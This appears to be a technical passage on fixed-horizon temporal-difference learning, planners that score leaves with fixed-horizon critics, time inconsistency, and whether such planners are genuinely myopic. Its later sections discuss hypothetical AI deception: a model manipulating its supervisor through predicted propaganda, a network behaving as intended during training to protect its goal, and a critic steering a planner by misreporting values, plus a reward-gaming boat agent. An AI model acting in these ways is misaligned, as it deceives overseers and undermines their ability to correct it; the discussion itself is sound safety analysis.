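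Each of the seven states has its own weight, and all seven share an eighth. The estimate for each of the first six states is twice its own weight plus the shared weight, while the estimate for the seventh is its own weight plus twice the shared weight. When the program raises the estimate for one of the first six states, it raises the shared weight, which counts double in the seventh state's estimate and so in the next target. Ordinary TD learning diverges even though the weights can represent the correct values exactly, and even if the program uses exact averages instead of random samples.

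De Asis and colleagues ran one-step FHTD on this problem with horizons up to 100, in 1,000 runs of 10,000 steps. They corrected for the difference between the two policies with importance sampling, which multiplies each update by the ratio of the action's probability under the target policy to its probability under the policy that produced the data. The learned weights for the 100-step horizon varied widely at first but consistently settled at values that gave the correct estimate of zero in every state.

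The swings came partly from starting every horizon with the same weights, which made the longest horizon's updates the same as ordinary TD learning's for the first 99 steps. The two-state example behaves similarly. If ten horizons all start with a weight of 1 and the step size is 0.1, $w^{10}$ climbs to about 100 after 80 average updates and drops below 1 by the 200th. The ordinary TD weight has passed 1,600 after 80 updates and keeps growing. A planner that used a fixed-horizon critic during the climb would get badly inflated values.

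FHTD also converged, sometimes sooner, when the horizons began with different random weights. Learning the horizons one at a time, in order, was a more complete fix. In the thesis, De Asis compared two versions that used exact averages. One updated all the horizons together for 400 sweeps through the states and showed the same large swings. The other updated the first horizon for 400 sweeps, then the second, and so on, which eliminated the swings.

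A program that learns from each step as it happens can't reorder its updates as freely, but updating the shortest horizon first within every step still greatly reduced the early rise in error in 30 runs.

Baird's counterexample tests whether the estimates diverge, but it can't show how errors grow along the chain. All rewards are zero, so the correct value is zero at every horizon, and a correct weight of zero stays zero when multiplied by 1.94. The eight weights can also represent any set of values for the seven states, so the problem doesn't produce the lasting approximation error that made the two-state estimates so large.

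### What the convergence proofs assume

The matrix argument covers prediction with linear features. De Asis and colleagues also proved two results for FHQ-learning, where each target uses the best next action.

Their first theorem concerns linear function approximation. It says that the weights converge, with probability 1, to a set of weights at which the average update is zero. The data must come from a fixed policy that gives every action some chance in every state, and the influence of the starting state must fade at a steady rate. The theorem also assumes bounded rewards, features without redundancy and step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate. The most distinctive assumption is that the shorter horizons settle first:

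$$\gamma^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\text{error at horizon } h)^2\big] < \mathbb{E}\big[(\text{error at horizon } h+1)^2\big]$$

A horizon's error is the distance between its current estimate and the estimate it converges to. The left side uses the best action in each state, and the right side uses the actions in the data.

This condition plausibly describes how learning usually goes, because the targets for short horizons depend less on other estimates. De Asis and colleagues consider it less restrictive than the corresponding condition for ordinary linear Q-learning, which requires the agent's behaviour to be close to optimal already. But nobody can check the condition before training, since it describes the course of learning. It also fails whenever the estimate for a longer horizon reaches its final value before the estimate for the next shorter one.

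The assumption of a fixed policy excludes the usual way of using the algorithm, in which the agent acts on its latest estimates. De Asis and colleagues say that a similar result could hold if the policy changed smoothly with the weights. The policy doesn't change smoothly when the agent takes the action with the highest estimate, because a tiny change in the weights can switch it from one action to another.

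The second theorem covers neural networks and other general function approximators. It assumes that the approximator is *δ-strong*, meaning that a finite number of training steps can bring it within a distance δ of any target function it may have to learn. It also assumes that the targets change smoothly with the network's weights, and that every training step makes progress of at least c until learning stops.

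The minimum progress matters because the target is still moving while the shorter horizon learns. If a training step brings the network 0.10 closer to its current target, and that target is within 0.02 of its final position, then the step brings the network at least 0.10 − 2 × 0.02 = 0.06 closer to the final target. Once the shorter horizon has nearly settled, only a finite number of such steps can remain, so the next horizon settles too. The same argument then applies to each longer horizon in turn.

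De Asis and colleagues acknowledge that both main assumptions are doubtful for neural networks. Training can stall at a poor solution, so a network may not be δ-strong for any usefully small δ, although they argue that networks usually find good solutions in practice. If the progress per step shrinks towards zero, small errors might also add up and, in unusual cases, cause divergence. They suggest freezing the targets for several steps at a time and measuring progress over the whole period.

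Even where the assumptions hold, the theorem allows errors to build up. It guarantees that each horizon's values are within δ of a target computed from the learned values of the horizon below, which may be wrong. If every estimate is within 0.1 of its target and γ is 1, the error at horizon 64 could reach 6.4. But the distance in the theorem is typically an average over the data, so large errors in rarely sampled states may barely affect it, and those errors can grow as they did in the two-state example.

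A separate proof in *Finite Horizon Q-learning* avoids these assumptions by using a table of values. It covers tasks with a deadline, including those whose rewards and transitions change from one stage to the next, and allows a discount of 1. The values remain bounded and converge to the optimal ones with probability 1. The algorithm updates every state, action and stage in each round, so the proof needs no condition about which horizon settles first. But because it uses a table rather than function approximation, it does not cover the deadly triad.

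### Shared layers break the argument

These arguments all require each horizon to have its own weights, and De Asis concedes in the thesis that shared layers violate this condition. With shared layers, an update to the five-step value also changes the four-step value, which supplies the target for the five-step value, so the feedback loop returns.

In the two-state example, sharing weights across horizons can make learning diverge. Suppose that all horizons above zero share one weight and the program averages their updates. The one-step horizon contributes a coefficient of 1.03, and each longer horizon contributes −0.97. The total is slightly positive with two horizons, so the weight still converges, but it is negative with three or more, so the weight diverges as it does in ordinary TD learning.

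Real networks have separate output weights for each horizon, so they fall between this extreme and complete separation. De Asis argues that the same stability reasoning applies to the output weights if the shared layers settle or change slowly, which a smaller step size for those layers could encourage. In the lunar-landing task, a network with shared layers trained steadily without a target network. This shows that sharing layers doesn't always cause instability, but it doesn't restore the guarantee.

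### Stability without a short horizon

The chain of value functions can start from the long-run value of the behaviour policy (the policy that produced the data) instead of from zero, as in *Chaining Value Functions for Off-Policy Learning* (Schmitt, Shawe-Taylor and van Hasselt, 2022). Ordinary TD learning can find this value without diverging because the data and the policy match. The first link then estimates the value of following the target policy for one step and the behaviour policy forever after. The second link covers two steps of the target policy, and so on.

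Suppose that the behaviour policy earns 1 per step, the target policy earns 2 per step and the discount is 0.99. Their long-run values are 100 and 200. A ten-step fixed-horizon value for the target policy is about 19.1, because it leaves out rewards after the tenth step. The tenth link of Schmitt and colleagues' chain has a value of about 109.6, because it also includes the discounted rewards from following the behaviour policy after that.

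The chain is stable for the same reason FHTD is. The same matrix, $\Phi^\top D\,\Phi$, multiplies each link's weights, and each link depends only on the one before it. Schmitt and colleagues prove that the average updates converge for a chain of any fixed length, even if all the links learn at once, as long as the step size is small enough. Their proof combines all the weights into one update. Because the links depend on each other in only one direction, each link's own matrix determines whether the whole system is stable. The same reasoning works for a chain that starts from zero, so it covers linear FHTD prediction without assuming that the shorter horizons settle first.

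Stability therefore comes from the one-way chain, not from ignoring the distant future. Off-policy learning can be stable and still estimate long-run value, so stability alone is not a reason to choose a critic that leaves out the long run.

Errors can still grow when the chain starts from a long-run value. Schmitt and colleagues derive a general version of the multiplier in the two-state example, which determines whether longer chains approach the solution that ordinary TD learning is meant to find or move away from it. They generated random problems and found that ordinary off-policy TD learning diverged in about 20% of them, while sufficiently long chains reached the solution in nearly all. However, these problems had as many features as states, so the estimates could match any set of values exactly, which nearly guarantees that errors shrink along the chain. The two-state example has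 one feature for two states, and most practical problems have far fewer features than states.

Schmitt and colleagues pointed out that because all rewards in Baird's original problem are zero, a method that simply pushed every weight towards zero would appear to find the right answer. They added rewards that made the target policy's correct value 100 in every state at a discount of 0.99, while the behaviour policy's value remained zero. They also built a problem with three states in a row and the same correct values. Each method learned from 100,000 steps with the best step size they could find, and the chains had up to 256 links.

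| Method (discount 0.99) | Typical error, Baird's problem with rewards | Typical error, three-state problem |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary off-policy TD | diverged | diverged |
| TD without off-policy correction | 99.3 | 102.8 |
| Emphatic TD | diverged | diverged |
| Gradient TD (GTD2) | 83.4 | 139.6 |
| Gradient TD (TDC) | 87.0 | 43.6 |
| Chain, all links learned at once | 72.6 | 77.9 |
| Chain, one link at a time | 0.0 | 0.2 |

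Predicting zero everywhere would give an error of 100, so the chain that learned all its links at once was stable but still badly wrong. In theory, both versions of the chain reach the same final answer, which suggests that the difference comes from unfinished learning. At a discount of 0.9, learning all the links at once gave an error of at most 0.4 on the same problems.

FHTD also normally trains all its horizons at once, so these experiments are a reason for caution about it, although they did not include it. The experiments also support using longer steps between links. On the three-state problem, Schmitt and colleagues found that eight links of eight steps each had a much lower error than eight links of one step each. Longer links rely more heavily on importance sampling, which makes individual updates noisier.

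## What does a planner optimise when a fixed-horizon critic scores its leaves?

With an exact model and an exact critic for the best h-step behaviour, a planner that searches to depth d maximises the reward over a window of L = d + h steps, and nothing after the window can affect its choice. Planners usually use critics to avoid such a limit, with the value at each leaf estimating all the reward after the search, so that even a shallow search can pursue distant rewards.

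### Leaf values that cover the whole future

Engineers call receding-horizon planning *model predictive control*, or MPC, and the planner a *controller*. They usually minimise costs instead of maximising rewards, and they call the value at a leaf the *terminal cost*. Hatch and Boots (2021) explain in *The Value of Planning for Infinite-Horizon Model Predictive Control* that a controller makes myopic decisions if it simulates too few steps, but that an accurate value function at the leaves in effect gives it an infinite horizon.

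If the long-run value is perfect, search depth doesn't matter. Hamze, Houshmand and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learned Terminal Costs for Short-Horizon Model Predictive Control of Autonomous Trucks* that even a one-step search then finds an optimal action, as long as the search and the critic use the same discount.

They tested an imperfect, learned value in a simulation. A truck planned in steps of 0.4 seconds as it drove on a three-lane highway among vehicles that reacted to it. One controller scored its leaves with a learned long-run value and another scored them as zero. Each configuration drove 100 episodes.

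| Search depth | Zero at the leaves: episodes with a collision | Cost per step | Learned value at the leaves: episodes with a collision | Cost per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 234,519 | 0% | 1,475 |
| 2 | 0% | 1,769 | 0% | 585 |
| 3 | 0% | 830 | 0% | 329 |
| 4 | 0% | 1,259 | 0% | 979 |
| 5 | 0% | 754 | 1% | 1,872 |

A leaf value of zero is the shortest possible fixed-horizon critic, with h = 0, so the controller without a learned value had windows of one to five steps. With a one-step window, it kept its speed until the gap to a slower vehicle was small, but extending the window to two steps prevented every collision.

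Hamze and colleagues conclude that a learned value gives better driving with a shorter search, based on a cost of 329 at depth 3 compared with 754 at depth 5. The evidence for this is weaker than for the benefit at depth 1. Costs varied so much between episodes that the difference is only about 1.7 standard errors, if the episodes were independent. The shorter search also took 92 milliseconds per decision, compared with 18 for the longer one, because it evaluated a neural network at its leaves.

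Other work reports similar benefits. *GP–RL–MPC* (2026) compares controllers with the same model, costs and search depth, and finds that a learned terminal cost reduced tracking error by 77% to 86% over five training runs. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) contrasts TD-MPC2, which adds a learned value at the end of each simulated sequence, with PETS, which has no such value and must simulate further to find distant rewards, compounding its model's errors.

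In *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Banerjee, Rahmani and colleagues illustrate what the leaf value contributes. An agent can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, and both routes look equally good within the search. Further along, the right-hand route has a puddle that would reduce the agent's reward. The search doesn't reach the puddle, but the learned value at the leaves reflects it, so the agent goes left.

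### Search and critic add up

Now replace the long-run value with a fixed-horizon critic. Write $v_*^h(s)$ for the best average h-step reward from state s, which FHQ-learning tries to learn. For any value function v, define

$$(Tv)(s) = \max_a \mathbb{E}\left[R + \gamma\, v(S')\right]$$

where R is the reward for action a in state s, and S′ is the next state. Applying T once adds one step of the best possible choice in front of whatever v already covers. The best zero-step value is zero and each longer horizon adds one step, so $v_*^h = T^h 0$, which means T applied h times to zero.

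An exact search does the same calculation. It starts with the values at the leaves and works back to the current state, choosing the best action at every state on the way. A search of depth d therefore applies T to the leaf values d times. With the critic at the leaves, the result is

$$T^d v_*^h = T^d\, T^h 0 = T^{d+h}\, 0 = v_*^{L}$$

The planner also picks the same first action as an agent that had learned $Q^L$ exactly and did no search. *How to Combine Tree-Search Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that a search of depth d picks the same action as a one-step search whose leaf values are $T^{d-1}v$. Here those values are $v_*^{L-1}$, so the planner maximises $Q^L$, the next reward plus the best return it can get in the following L − 1 steps.

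Take the earlier choice between an immediate reward of 2, with nothing after it, and the rewards 1, 0, 0, 10. With γ = 1:

| Search depth d | Critic horizon h | Window L | Value of waiting for the 10 | Value of taking the 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 + critic's 10 = 11 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 + 0 + critic's 10 = 11 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 1 + 0 + 0 + 10 = 11 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 + 0 + critic's 0 = 1 | 2 |

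The planner waits however four steps are divided between search and critic. With three steps in total, it takes the reward of 2. A deeper search therefore doesn't make the planner look further ahead if the critic's horizon gets shorter by the same amount.

The division of steps between search and critic still affects the amount of computation. With four actions and no randomness, a ten-step search has 4¹⁰ leaves, or about a million. A three-step search with a seven-step critic covers the same ten steps with 64 leaves, but requires training the critic first.

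The result assumes that the search can choose a different action for each state it might reach. Many MPC planners, including TD-MPC2, instead compare fixed sequences of actions. This makes no difference when outcomes are certain, but it can when they are random. Suppose one action reveals the result of a coin toss, and the next action pays 1 if it names the result correctly. Another option pays 0.7 for certain. A planner that fixes two actions in advance can only guess the result, so it values the bet at 0.5 and takes the 0.7. A planner that searches one step and uses a one-step critic also looks two steps ahead, but it values the bet at 1 and takes it, because the critic scores the state after the coin is revealed, when the agent can name the result correctly.

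### Changes beyond the window make no difference

Suppose two environments have the same current state. In everything the agent could reach from it within L steps, they offer the same actions, with the same average rewards and the same probabilities of reaching each next state. After that, they may differ in any way. A planner with an exact model and an exact critic for each environment has the same set of best actions in both.

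The proof works backwards from the end of the window. Call a state k steps away if the agent could be there after exactly k steps. The claim is that for every j from 0 to L, the best j-step value is the same in both environments at all states L − j steps away.

For j = 0, the claim holds because both values are zero. Now suppose it holds for j − 1, and take any state L − j steps away. The environments agree there, so each action has the same average reward and leads to the same next states with the same probabilities. Those next states are L − j + 1 steps away, where the best (j − 1)-step values match by assumption. Each action therefore has the same j-step value in both environments, so the best j-step value is also the same. At j = L, the state is the current one, so the planner has the same best actions in both environments. If several actions tie, it needs the same tie-breaking rule to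 choose the same one.

The planner computes exactly these values. The critic supplies the h-step values at leaves d steps away, and the search fills in the rest.

In the obstacle example, suppose the window is ten steps long and the puddle affects only the eleventh reward. A planner with a fixed-horizon critic would be indifferent between left and right, whichever side the puddle was on and however bad it was. A planner with a long-run critic could favour the dry side because its leaf values include the puddle's effect on reward. Similarly, a chess program whose critic predicts the winner takes account of events far beyond the last position it searches.

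The result covers one decision at a time. After one step, the puddle comes within range, and the planner can avoid it if another route remains. If avoiding it required a different first step, it comes within range too late. The result also requires the critic to be exact, which a learned critic never quite is.

### Leaves at different depths

Many search programs look further along promising branches than along others, so their leaves lie at different depths. To compare the branches fairly, the planner needs a different horizon for each depth. A leaf k steps from the current state needs the value for L − k steps:

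$$R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} R_k + \gamma^k V^{L-k}(s_k)$$

Here $s_k$ is the state at the leaf, and $R_1$ to $R_k$ are the simulated rewards on the way to it. Every branch then covers L steps, and the earlier argument still applies because the search works back from the correct value at each leaf.

Using the same critic horizon at leaves of different depths can reverse the planner's choice. Suppose branch A gives a reward of 1 per step and branch B gives 1.2, and the planner has searched A to a depth of six but B only to a depth of two. With a four-step critic at both leaves, A scores 6 + 4 = 10 and B scores 2.4 + 4.8 = 7.2, so the planner chooses A. However, A's total covers ten steps and B's covers only six. Over ten steps, B would score 12 to A's 10, but its leaf would need an eight-step value.

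If the numbers are costs, the bias reverses, and Branch B seems better at 7.2 because the planner has counted fewer of its costs. Using one horizon for all leaves therefore favours deeply searched branches when rewards are positive and shallowly searched ones when rewards are negative. A long-run critic avoids this bias because its value covers everything after the leaf, whatever the leaf's depth.

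One-step FHTD suits uneven trees because it learns values for every horizon up to H. If H is at least L − 1, the planner can stop anywhere after the first step. If H is smaller, every branch must be at least L − H steps deep. If the network has one set of outputs for each horizon, a single evaluation of a leaf gives all the values, and the planner uses the one for the number of steps remaining. The n-step version skips horizons, which restricts where the search can stop. For example, with L = 12 and values only for horizons 4 and 8, a branch must end at depth 4 or 8, or continue for all 12 steps.

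A planner also has to keep track of how many steps it took to reach a state. Search programs often save computation by storing one value for each state and reusing it whenever another route leads there. With a fixed-horizon critic, a state reached after three steps and again after five needs two values, because the second route leaves two fewer steps in the window.

### Which behaviour does the critic predict?

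So far, the critic has predicted the reward from the best possible h-step behaviour. It could instead predict the reward from following a given policy π for h steps, which is what FHTD learns. The planner then finds the best d actions, assuming π takes over for the last h steps.

Control engineers have studied this arrangement without a learned critic. In *Stability and performance in MPC using a finite-tail cost*, Köhler and Allgöwer (2021) analyse a controller that searches d steps ahead and whose terminal cost is the cost of following a known control rule for exactly h more steps. They note that this is equivalent to planning over the whole window, which is again d + h steps (N + M in their notation), with the rule fixing the last h actions.

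However, the division between search and critic now matters. *The Role of Lookahead and Approximate Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) writes $T_\mu$ for one step of a given policy μ and T for one step of the best choice. For a policy π, the planner's value is

$$T^d\, T_\pi^h\, 0$$

which is never more than $T^{d+h}0$. Replacing one step of π with one step of search can only raise this value or leave it unchanged. Suppose that π would turn off the path just before the reward of 10 in the earlier example. A four-step search finds the 10, but a three-step search followed by one step of π does not, so that planner takes the 2.

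Simulating a policy for several steps needs less computation than searching over every action. *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) suggests that the simulation can perform about as well as a deeper search, but says this is difficult to prove in general.

The truck experiment is a warning against relying on this. Hamze and colleagues tested a controller that simulated a simple driving rule for 10 or 20 steps after its search. With a search depth of one and 10 steps of the rule, it had a window of 11 steps and collided in 39% of episodes. The controller that searched two steps and then used a value of zero had a window of only two steps but never collided. Extending the rule from 10 steps to 20 increased collisions at every search depth. The researchers attribute this to the growing difference, over the longer simulation, between the simulated traffic and the traffic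 the truck actually met. The truck also planned again at every step, so the rule did not match how it would go on to drive.

A given policy can also make the distant future affect a value computed over a short window. Suppose a planner with d = 1 and h = 4 has to choose between two routes. One gives a reward of 0.5 at every step. The other gives nothing on the first step and then reaches a fork, where turning right gives 1 per step and turning left gives nothing until a reward of 1,000 at step 50.

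A policy trained for the long run turns left at the fork, towards the prize. Its four-step value there is zero, so the planner takes the steady route, which is worth 2.5. Without the prize, the same training would produce a policy that turned right. The value at the fork would then be 4, and the planner would head for the fork instead. The prize therefore changes the planner's first action, even though it is 45 steps beyond the window. The planner moves away from the prize because the critic's value reflects the reward of 4 that the policy gives up by turning left, but not the prize it gets later.

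The two environments are identical within the window, but the policies trained in them differ. If the policy were the same in both, the planner would make the same choice. A critic for the best four-step behaviour would value the fork at 4 with or without the prize.

A long-run critic can also predict the rewards of a particular policy. *Economic Model Predictive Control with Policy-Guided Terminal Ingredients* (2026) starts from an existing policy and its value over an infinite horizon. *Double Horizon Model-Based Policy Optimization* (Kubo, Parmas and Ishii, 2025) adds the reward from five simulated steps to a critic's prediction of the long-run reward of the policy being trained. Hamze and colleagues avoided this kind of critic for the truck because it would bias the search towards the policy's behaviour. Cutting such a value off after h steps removes the later rewards from the total,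 but they still influence the policy's choices.

### Plans that the planner never carries out

A receding-horizon planner can make a good plan at every step and still do badly, because its next plan may be different. Suppose that waiting gives a reward of 0.1 per step, while leaving gives a reward of 3 and ends the episode. The window is L = 10 and γ = 1. The run stops after 20 steps, but neither the model nor the critic includes this limit.

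At the first step, leaving immediately is worth 3 and waiting for the whole ten-step window is worth 1. The best plan is to wait nine times and leave on the tenth step, for 0.9 + 3 = 3.9, so the planner waits. At the second step, it has a new ten-step window, so the best plan is the same. The planned departure is always nine steps away, and the run ends before the planner leaves.

| Behaviour | Reward over the run |
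|---|---|
| Plan again at every step | 2.0 |
| Leave immediately | 3.0 |
| Make one ten-step plan and follow it | 3.9 |
| Wait 19 times and leave on the last step | 4.9 |

The planner earns less than it would have earned by following any of its first eleven plans. Dividing the ten steps differently between search and critic wouldn't help, because the window would still move forward after every action.

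Part of the loss arises because the model and critic leave out the end of the run. If they included it, the window would stop moving forward there, and the planner would leave on the last step and earn 4.9. A planner with a long-run critic could also lose reward if the ending were left out. With a discount of 0.99, it would value waiting forever at 10, so it would wait and earn 2.0, but unlike the fixed-horizon planner, it would be following its plan.

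*Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives an example that doesn't depend on a hidden ending. At each step, an agent can either collect a reward, which it can do only once, or move on and receive nothing for that step. The available reward grows from 1/2 to 2/3, then 3/4 and so on. An agent with a two-step window always plans to collect at the next step, so it never collects anything. An agent with an ordinary discount factor of 0.9 would collect 3/4 at the third step, because after that the reward grows too slowly to justify the delay.

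Researchers call this behaviour *time inconsistency*. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) explains that the agent incorrectly anticipates its own actions. Like an agent that acts on $Q^H$, the planner computes values as if its window will shrink with each step, but it looks ten steps ahead every time.

An agent that plans for a fixed lifetime doesn't have this problem, because its window gets shorter with every step. Lattimore and Hutter show that, among weightings that move forward with the agent, only an ordinary discount with no cut-off guarantees consistent plans. A discount inside the window can still help in particular cases. In the waiting example, any γ below about 0.967 makes the planner leave immediately, because delaying the 3 then loses more than the extra 0.1 adds.

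Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, observed the same pattern in a tree-search planner with hyperbolic weights, which also change the agent's preferences over time. The planner could take a reward of 4 at any step or earn 1,000 by choosing another action six times in a row. At one setting, it planned at every step to take the 4 once and then start on the 1,000. It never started, and it earned 792 over 200 steps, while a planner that started immediately earned 33,000. The reported setting is hard to explain because the paper's own formula would favour starting immediately, but the recorded plans show repeated postponement.

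How often this matters depends on the task. Lattimore and Hutter note that game programs with a fixed search depth also have a moving window, yet serious inconsistency seems rare in them. They suggest that most strategic games don't reward delay in this way.

Another possible remedy is to train the critic on the planner's own behaviour. In the waiting example, take d = 1 and h = 9. If the planner has always waited, the critic predicts 0.9 for the nine steps after the next one. Waiting is then worth 1.0 and leaving is worth 3, so the planner leaves. Once the critic has learned this, it predicts that the planner will leave at the next step. Waiting is now worth 0.1 + 3 = 3.1, so the planner goes back to waiting. Its choice can change each time the critic learns its latest behaviour. It could settle only by choosing at random, with about a 19% chance of leaving at each step, which makes the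 two options equally good.

Such a critic also weakens the guarantee about the distant future. The planner's action at the tenth step of the window depends on rewards up to the nineteenth, and its predictions for those steps depend on rewards later still. *Time consistency and moving horizons for risk measures* (2009) describes the same chain for investors, who must consider tomorrow's horizon if they take tomorrow's decisions into account. Repeating the argument extends the horizon into the distant future. The planner would still add up only ten steps of reward, but its predictions of its own behaviour during those steps could depend on rewards far outside them.

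## Is such a planner genuinely myopic?

A planner with an exact model and an exact critic takes no account of rewards beyond its window, as the invariance proof showed. People who call a system myopic often mean more than that, and three claims are easy to run together:

- The planner's objective leaves out every reward after step L.
- Nothing inside the trained system works out what will happen after step L.
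- The system's behaviour does not serve any long-run aim.

The proof supports only the claim about the objective, and only when the components are exact.

A planner with a short-term objective may still have to estimate long-term outcomes. Suppose a planner trades shares over a five-day window, and its reward is the daily change in the value of its holdings. The price on day five depends on what investors expect the company to earn over many years, so an accurate five-day critic may have to estimate those earnings in some form. But the earnings affect the planner's reward only through the price. If they changed and the price over the next five days did not, the planner would make the same trades.

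A planner's behaviour can also serve a long-term goal that is not in its objective. Suppose a robot collects a reward of 1 at each marker along a 1,000-step path to a building site. Planning only ten steps ahead, it follows the markers all the way and appears to be heading for the site. If someone removed the site and left the markers, it would walk the same path. The long-term goal belongs to whoever placed the markers. A person who wants a dam in twenty years can likewise get a short-sighted planner to build it by rewarding each day's work.

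### Does short-range training produce short-range reasoning?

AI safety researchers have mostly debated this question in the context of *myopic training*, which rewards an agent based only on feedback about its current action. MONA, a method developed by Farquhar and colleagues, is an example.

Sceptics point out that such feedback can require long-range reasoning. If a supervisor scores every action by its true long-run value, an agent trained on these scores has to work out long-run values to choose well. It therefore benefits from the same planning as an agent trained directly on the long-run reward.

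The equivalence also works in the other direction. Let M(s, a) be any set of one-step scores, and define a reward

$$R(s,a,s') = M(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a')$$

An agent that maximises the long-run total of this reward has M as its optimal Q-function. For example, if an action scores 5, the best score in the next state is 4 and γ is 0.9, the reward is 5 − 0.9 × 4 = 1.4. Adding the discounted future value of 3.6 gives 5 again. So for every myopic training scheme there is a long-run scheme that favours the same actions.

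Defenders reply that this proves too much, because the same formula turns a table of random scores into a reward function, yet an agent that follows random scores isn't pursuing anything. Their own argument is about what happens when the feedback is wrong. If the reward is too high in some state, a long-run agent has a reason to travel there from many steps away, whereas a myopic agent will take a wrongly approved action when it can but has no reason to seek out the opportunity. One well-known boat-racing agent went round in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race, which a person scoring each turn of the wheel would probably not have approved of.

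Sceptics answer that a supervisor who can train a very capable agent this way must predict where its actions lead, and that the agent could manipulate the supervisor through those predictions. Suppose a model writes a novel one paragraph at a time and spreads propaganda through the later chapters. To score the first paragraph, the supervisor predicts the rest of the book, is persuaded by the predicted propaganda, and gives the paragraph a higher score. Waiting to see the real consequences before scoring doesn't help, because a successful manipulation would then raise the score of every step that led to it. Feedback based on imitation may avoid the problem, because a score that measures only how closely the output matches what the supervisor would have written doesn't depend on the output's consequences.

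Both sides largely accept that myopic training does not guarantee myopic reasoning. They disagree about whether supervisors make fewer dangerous mistakes when scoring single actions, and about how capable an agent trained that way could be.

Two further arguments suggest that training might favour long-term goals in a large network. The first is that such goals may be simpler to represent, since "collect stamps until midnight" adds an end date to "collect stamps". The second is that training might reward deception. If a network's short-term goal differs slightly from the one its designers intended, it scores lower than it could. A network that also cared about what happens after training would have a reason to behave as intended for now, so that training doesn't change its goal. This would raise its score, so training might push it towards caring about the long term. This second argument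 is a conjecture, and it requires a network that understands how training will change it.

### Which of these arguments apply to an explicit planner?

An explicit planner adds up simulated rewards and critic values in code that people wrote. Training can't change that formula, so the argument about simplicity is much weaker here than it is for a single network that chooses actions directly. It remains uncertain what the critic's values represent and what any learned model will predict.

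Training pushes a fixed-horizon critic to predict the total reward over exactly h steps, and including later rewards increases its error. If every training episode is shorter than h, however, training cannot distinguish the h-step return from the full return, because the two are equal. A critic with a horizon of 64 that has seen only 50-step episodes could have learned either, and its predictions in longer episodes depend on how the network generalises. Any critics with horizons below 50 would still have learned to exclude rewards beyond their horizons.

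The argument that one-step scores can require long-range reasoning applies when a person or program sets the rewards by judging later consequences, but not when the reward is something like the distance a robot has just covered. The manipulation argument likewise applies only when a supervisor's judgement supplies the rewards.

A small network trained only to predict a number is unlikely to deceive. Deception is more plausible if the critic is a large general-purpose model, perhaps one that can imitate people with long-term plans. The planner follows the highest leaf values, so such a critic could steer it by misreporting them, even without control of the search. The explicit structure reduces the problem by confining it to the learned parts.

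The planner's choices can also depend on the distant future in more ordinary ways that need no hidden goals. Some give the planner a real preference about later rewards, meaning that its choices shift reliably towards distant gains and away from distant losses. Others only add errors that happen to correlate with later rewards.

### A critic that bootstraps from itself

A critic labelled with horizon h can still estimate returns over the whole future. One example comes from *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026). The study used recordings of 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 driving on a simulated highway to infer how far ahead people look. Its system trains a separate policy and critic for each planning depth, such as 2, 3, 5 and 10 steps for the road crossing, and another network mixes the policies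 according to the situation.

The critic for depth h learns from the prediction error

$$\delta_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma V^h(S_{t+1}) - V^h(S_t)$$

and its target adds up h of these errors:

$$V^h(S_t) + \sum_{k=0}^{h-1} (\gamma\lambda)^k\, \delta_{t+k}$$

Here γ is 0.99 and λ, which reduces the weight on later errors, is 0.95. The sum stops after h terms, like a fixed-horizon target, but every error contains $V^h$ at the next state, where FHTD would use $V^{h-1}$. With h = 1, the target is $R_{t+1} + \gamma V^h(S_{t+1})$, the ordinary temporal-difference target.

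To see what the critic converges to, suppose that it stores a separate value for each state and that the policy is fixed. Let r hold the average reward in each state and P the probabilities of moving between states. The average one-step error is then $\bar\delta = r + \gamma P V^h - V^h$. Learning settles when the average of the whole sum is zero:

$$\left[I + \gamma\lambda P + \dots + (\gamma\lambda P)^{h-1}\right]\bar\delta = 0$$

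Multiplying the bracket by $I - \gamma\lambda P$ gives $I - (\gamma\lambda P)^h$. This matrix is invertible because γλ is less than 1, so the bracket is invertible too. The only solution is therefore $\bar\delta = 0$, or

$$V^h = r + \gamma P V^h$$

This is the equation for the ordinary long-run discounted value, which does not depend on h. If the reward is 1 at every step forever, the critics for depths 2 and 10 both converge to 100, whereas the correct fixed-horizon values are 1.99 and 9.56.

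Kim and colleagues do not claim that their planner is myopic. They describe $V^h$ as an estimate of the value beyond the window and show that, if the critic is exact, the average learning signal for the policy is the same at every depth h. Depth matters in their system because real critics are inexact and a larger h relies more on observed rewards. The policies they trained for different depths did act differently.

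The mixture of policies predicted 64.7% of the pedestrians' actions in episodes it had not trained on, compared with 54.9% for a standard long-range model. This improvement can't show that people disregard later rewards, because each policy in the mixture learned from a critic that includes them. In the road-crossing task, for instance, training added a bonus of up to 100 for reaching the other side. Through the critic, this bonus raises the value of states long before the end, even at a depth of two.

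A planner that used such a critic at its leaves would have a preference about the far future. It would seek distant rewards and avoid distant penalties, discounting each by a factor of γ per step of delay. The planner's search would not reveal this fault, but it is easy to find in the training code by following the chain of targets down from $V^h$. In a true fixed-horizon critic, the chain ends at $V^0 = 0$ and never returns to $V^h$.

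### Networks shared across horizons

When horizons share weights, a network's estimate for one horizon can be affected by the targets for others, even if every target is correct. The horizons shared weights in the lunar-landing network of De Asis and colleagues, and they also do when one network takes h as an input.

Suppose a network takes the horizon h as an input, but its predictions in any given state must be linear in h. In one state, the next five rewards are 0 and the five after that are 1. The correct predictions are 0 up to horizon 5, then 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The line that best fits all ten predicts about 1.2 at horizon 5 and −1.1 at horizon 1. If the later rewards were 0, the line would be flat and both predictions would be correct.

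Rewards that the critics are supposed to leave out would make a planner favour this state with the five-step critic and avoid it with the one-step critic. A real preference for later reward would not change sign with the horizon, so this is an error correlated with future rewards. Real networks are far more flexible than a straight line, and the error should shrink as capacity and data increase.

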